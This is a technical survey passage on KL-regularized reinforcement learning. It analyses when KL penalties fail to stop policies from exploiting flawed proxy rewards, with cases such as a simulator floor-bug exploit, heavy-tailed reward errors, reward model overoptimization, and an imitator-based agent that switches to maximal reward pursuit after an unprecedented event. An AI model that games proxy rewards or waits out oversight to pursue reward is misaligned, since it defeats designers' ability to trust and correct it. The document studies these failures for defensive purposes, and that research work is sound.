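### Fitting log-ratios by regression

Zhang's KLPO, the least-squares method that treats the unknown normalizer as a free intercept, avoids a separate KL estimate. For sampled answers $y_i$ to one prompt, the regression minimizes

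$$\sum_i\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}-\frac{r(y_i)}{\beta}-c\Big)^2$$

over the policy and the intercept $c$. In the math example at $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratios of both solutions should be 10 higher than that of a wrong answer, and equal to each other. If the policy raises the common solution to 0.998 and lets the rare one fall to 0.0016, their log-ratios are 2.4 and −1.8. The regression then pushes the policy back toward equal log-ratios, even though both solutions have the same reward.

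If the model can represent the tilted distribution, the squared error is zero at that distribution for any sampling policy that can produce every answer. The sampling policy affects only the weight of each answer in the error. But KLPO also uses the sampling policy as its reference, so each fit tilts the policy that generated the latest batch, and the original model no longer appears in the loss.

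If every fit were exact, the odds between equally rewarded answers would still stay the same over any number of rounds. Inexact fits may change those odds, and each new reference includes the errors from the previous round. If the odds have drifted from 9:1 to 240:1 by the time the reference changes, even a perfect fit in the next round keeps them at 240:1.

### Zero penalties and moving references

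Published methods for training reasoning models differ on whether to keep a fixed reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* states that most practical methods include a KL term. Dymetman calls GRPO the dominant algorithm and says it optimizes the usual penalized objective. He also cites two influential exceptions from 2025, *DAPO* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which recommend dropping the penalty. *Equilibrate RLHF* says that resetting the reference is common practice when training on human preferences. These papers establish that dropping the penalty and resetting the reference are standard options, but they do not count how many models use them.

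A small KL coefficient can have nearly the same effect as none. GX-Chen and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.03 in the main runs of their experiment in which a model writes 1 or 2. If the original model wrote 1 four times as often as 2, a policy that always writes 1 has a KL of 0.22 nats, so the penalty is less than 0.007 even with a coefficient of 0.03. Random drift or a grader that scores the two answers slightly differently can easily outweigh that.

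Without a penalty, the starting model, the optimizer and the random samples determine which always-correct policy training reaches, so the formula for the optimum can't predict it. With resets, the formula predicts the result of one round at a time. It gives the final policy in terms of the original model only if every earlier round reached its optimum.

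## When the reward or the reference policy is unreliable

If the reward is wrong, reaching the optimum of the training objective can produce a worse policy than falling short of it. Designers usually train on a proxy reward, such as a simulator's score or a model fitted to people's comparisons, and rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy in the range where the proxy is accurate. This works only if the penalty outweighs the proxy's errors and the reference policy behaves well.

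### A one-in-a-million exploit

Suppose a bug in a physics simulator lets a robot gain speed by pushing its foot through the floor. The reference policy does this in one run in a million. All its other runs earn the same proxy reward, and the exploit earns more. By the log-odds rule, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by the exponential of its extra reward divided by $\beta$:

| Extra proxy reward | Optimal probability of the exploit | KL from the reference |
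|---|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 10β | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 13.8β | 50% | 6.2 |
| 20β | 99.8% | 13.8 |

A policy that always uses the exploit incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln10^6\approx13.8\beta$, so the exploit becomes more likely than not once its advantage exceeds about that amount, and the change is abrupt. A designer who tests the policy in the first row would see the exploit about once in 6,700 runs, but dividing $\beta$ by four would make it nearly certain.

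*GARDO* (2025) applies the same rule to image generators. If two images are equally likely under the reference, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more likely, even when the worse image has the higher proxy reward.

### What a small KL rules out

A limit on KL does restrict rare events, and the result for a single decision shows by how much. Treat any function $f$ as a reward with coefficient 1. No policy can score higher than the log of the normalizer, so

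$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^f].$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call this the entropy inequality. Let $f$ be $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ on an event $E$ that has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference, and zero elsewhere. The average of $e^f$ under the reference is $\varepsilon\cdot(1/\varepsilon)+(1-\varepsilon)$, which is less than 2. Therefore

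$$\pi(E)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For the simulator bug, which the reference triggers once in a million runs, the bound at a KL of 5 nats is 41.2%. This guarantee is weak, but it can hardly be improved, because a policy that uses the exploit 41.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference has a KL of 5 nats. At the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted, the bound is 63%, and above 13.1 nats it exceeds 1. The bound falls slowly as events become rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of $\varepsilon$. For an event with probability one in a trillion, it is still 21% at 5 nats.

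The inequality is loose only when the KL is small. At zero KL, it allows the exploit a probability of 5%, even though the policy is then identical to the reference. By exact calculation, a KL limit alone keeps the exploit's probability below 1% only if it is set to about 0.08 nats or less.

Mroueh's square-root bound on gains in reward also limits how much the proxy can overstate the true reward on average. Let $X$ be the proxy minus the true reward. Suppose $X$ is Gaussian under the reference, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. For a policy at a KL of 8 nats from the reference, the proxy then overstates the true reward by at most 2 on average. A bound of this kind requires the average of $e^{tX}$ under the reference to be finite for some positive $t$, and some error distributions don't meet this condition.

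### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that KL regularization gives no protection when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, because for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy meets both.

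Suppose that under the reference policy, a proxy reward exceeds $u$ with probability $1/u^3$ for $u\ge1$, so its average is 1.5. A new policy raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $T$ to $10/T$ but keeps the reference's relative probabilities among rewards above $T$ and among the rest.

| Threshold T | Reference probability above T | New probability | Average proxy reward | KL | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
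|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16.3 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |

As $T$ grows, the policy exploits the reward less often but receives more each time it does. The average reward stays near 16.5 while the KL approaches zero. We can make the average as high as we like by replacing 10 with a larger number, so the KL-regularized objective has no maximum for any $\beta$. Because $e^{u/\beta}$ grows faster than the tail probability shrinks, the normalizer $Z$ is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist.

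The true reward barely changes. If it is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, a KL of 0.0024 can move its average by at most 0.07 in either direction. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The catastrophe in this theorem is that the entire gain in proxy reward is worthless, though the true reward need not fall below its average under the reference policy.

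For language models, the proof assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A model with limited output length has finitely many possible answers, so its normalizer is finite. But if the largest rewards are very large, the optimal policy can still concentrate on them. If the rewards in the example stop at 1,000 and $\beta=10$, the optimal policy puts more than 99% of its probability on rewards above 950.

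The outcome is much better when the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the true reward $V$. The factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ then splits into one factor for $V$ and one for $X$, so the true reward has the same distribution as if the policy had been trained on it directly with the same $\beta$. The error only adds KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that an unbounded true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. This conclusion requires lighter tails than the paper's definition guarantees, because an exponential distribution with mean 1 counts as light-tailed but its normalizer is infinite for every $\beta\le1$.

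Independence between the error and the true reward $V$ matters as much as the tails do. Suppose $V$ is a standard Gaussian, and the error has mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The proxy is correct on average for every value of $V$. But as we select outputs with higher proxy rewards, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without bound, because nearly all the selected outputs have large errors and $V$ between −1 and 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but its conclusion that the true reward stops growing is correct.

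The researchers tested a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 units of reward for a KL of 13.35 nats, so this search found nothing like the policies in the theorem.

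These tests are reassuring about common outputs but provide little evidence about rare ones. If an exploit appears in one of every million texts, a sample of 16,000 has a 1.6% chance of containing it. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

### Other divergences

A designer can bound the proxy reward, but this introduces a new error if the true reward really has a heavy tail, as trading profits do. Another option is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

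$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while this divergence averages a power of the ratio and therefore penalizes large ratios more. In the heavy-tailed example, this divergence rises from 9.2 to 16.1 as the KL falls toward zero. For the simulator bug, a limit of 5 nats on the order-2 divergence caps the exploit's probability at 1.2%, compared with 41% under the same limit on KL. But the tighter cap restricts rare good behavior just as much, because no divergence from the reference can distinguish an exploit from a rare good solution.

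Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a small proxy reward model for training and a stronger one as the judge. They made the proxy's tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of order $\alpha$ from 2 to 10, the score was much steadier. But they used $\beta=1$ throughout, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for $\alpha>1$, so a stronger penalty may explain part of the improvement.

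The chi-squared divergence is closely related, since the order-2 Rényi divergence is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested a chi-squared penalty in five environments where training without a penalty exploited the proxy. The chi-squared penalty did about as well as the KL penalty or better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by maximizing a pessimistic lower bound on the true improvement over the reference.

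### Overoptimized reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as training raises the proxy reward. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

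The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the curves were approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(a-bd),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(a-b\log d).$$

The best-of-$N$ form peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and the reinforcement-learning form at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$N$ form to data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, while a larger policy did not overoptimize more. Independent noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward falls, because with noise alone the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning form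 also fits DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward attainable at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward at that KL. They compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. The result agrees with the theory, since the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward for its KL but not necessarily the highest true reward.

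*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with an ordinary proxy reward, a policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than one trained without it. But the two policies ended with different KL values, and early stopping might have helped as well. When the researchers trained the reward model to be pessimistic, the policy without a penalty did better, despite a large KL from the reference. The KL of a good policy therefore depends on how accurate the proxy is.

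Aouad and colleagues ask how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\,\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL part follows from the entropy inequality. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. A policy can do no better than choose the best of those. The useful KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so increasing them from 600 to 300,000 adds about 6.2 nats.

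Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. They used best-of-$N$ and reweighted samples from the reference, so they did not test whether reinforcement learning follows the same law.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong KL penalty limits the policy to roughly the quality of the reference, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead penalizes the size of the policy gradient, which favors policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. The paper argues that the proxy reward is more accurate for such policies.

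### An imitator is not the person it imitates

The bounds so far measure safety relative to the reference. If the reference is a model trained to imitate trusted people, a designer would prefer a bound relative to the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a small KL divergence from the imitator does not provide such a bound.

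Suppose the trusted people never make a robot jump, but the imitator gives jumping a probability of 0.01. The KL from the people's policy to the imitator is 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy that copies the imitator incurs no penalty, but the KL from that policy to the people's policy is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable program that might have produced the people's actions, and gives each a prior weight that halves with every additional bit of length. For any program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the first email to a particular office, and then pursues maximum reward. Both programs fit the data equally well because the event has not happened yet. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator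 must give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million.

A reinforcement learner can wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to pursuing reward. The total KL of switching is at most $20\ln2\approx13.9$ nats, however long the agent pursues reward afterward. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL limit needed for safety therefore barely rises as the training data grow.

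The danger arises only if near-maximal reward is harmful, the agent is capable enough to find a way to obtain it, and a simple unprecedented event occurs. No working program can implement the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, but a neural network may assign such switches much lower or higher probabilities than the ideal imitator would.

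One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had not been fine-tuned. An agent played a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral served as both the student and the reference. The agent's network limited the total KL divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. After a few empty turns had established the pattern, continuing it added little KL. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. With the same total KL limit, agents in longer conversations were silent at least as often, although their KL per token was lower. Average KL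 per token can therefore be low even when the agent's behavior has changed permanently.

A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that real teachers stay silent that often, and conclude that the imitator assigns too much probability to simple behavior. However, Mixtral's training text included more than transcripts of real lessons, and it may contain many malformed dialogues with empty turns. The experiment also does not show that silence was easy to reach because it was optimal, as the theorem would suggest. It included three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

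Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people assigns. Suppose three models remain plausible:

| Model | Walk | Turn | Jump | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

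The lowest probabilities add up to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. In theory, requests for help become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They mention ensembles of models as a possible approximation but are reluctant to recommend them where a mistake could be catastrophic.

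### A reference that is too certain

The Bayesian imitator keeps too many possibilities open in new situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues show in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that a neural network fitted to demonstrations can make the opposite mistake. Their reference policy is a network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions. Training rewards accurate predictions only in states where there are data. In other states the predicted variance collapses toward zero, so the reference is most certain where it has the least evidence.

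If the policy and the reference are Gaussians with means $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the reference's. If the reference's standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, the KL is 1.6 nats. It rises to 12.5 if $\sigma_0=0.1$ and about 1,300 if $\sigma_0=0.01$. The gradient of the penalty also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$, so it can overwhelm the reward and pull the policy toward the reference's poor guesses in unfamiliar states.

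The researchers fixed the mean of a reference policy that reached 60% of optimal performance and changed only its variance. Lowering the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 made the gradients explode and slowed or prevented learning. Neither adding an entropy bonus when fitting the reference nor averaging several networks prevented the variance from collapsing.

The fix is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts actions by comparison with recorded demonstrations. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows away from them. On a simulated task of opening a door with a robotic hand, the policy reached 90% success within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, an earlier method, needed four times as many. On three walking and running tasks, where the demonstrations came from a trained policy, the new method also beat all the others tested.

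The most informative comparison, on the door task, used references with the same mean but different variances. The policy succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but its success rate never exceeded 20% with variances from neural networks. The networks' variance had a floor of about 0.01, so a floor alone does not solve the problem. The Gaussian process requires more computation as the number of demonstrations grows. With 15,000 data points, each round of training on one running task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

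These experiments used accurate rewards. Making the reference policy broad in unfamiliar states helps the trained policy learn by letting it explore there, but it doesn't make a faulty reward safer, because it also gives more probability to any exploit those states contain.

### When every task has the same exploit

A reference learned alongside the task policies can also come to favor an exploit that the tasks share. This is an inference from Distral's mixture solution, not an experimental result. Suppose several tasks run in the simulator with the floor bug, and the exploit earns $5\beta$ more than other behavior in every task. Each task policy then multiplies the reference's odds of the exploit by $e^5$. Without an entropy bonus, the learned reference becomes the average of the task policies. They all use the exploit equally often, so the new reference uses it just as often, and the next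 round multiplies the odds by $e^5$ again.

| Round | Exploit probability, fixed reference | Exploit probability, learned reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 76.6% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 99.8% |

By the fourth round, the penalty on the exploit has almost vanished. Hiding the goal from the reference does not help, because the exploit is the same for every goal. If the designer then reuses the reference as a behavior prior, it carries the exploit into new tasks. An entropy bonus of weight $\kappa$ limits the growth of the exploit's probability, but the exploit still ends up $e^{5\beta/\kappa}$ times as likely as any single action that earns no extra reward, however rare the exploit was at first.

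A reference fitted once to recordings of human movement keeps the probability of the exploit low, because people's feet do not pass through floors and later training does not change the reference. The policy will still favor the exploit if its reward advantage is large enough, about $13.8\beta$ for a reference probability of one in a million. Human data can also already contain behavior that a proxy reward overrates, such as flattery in text.
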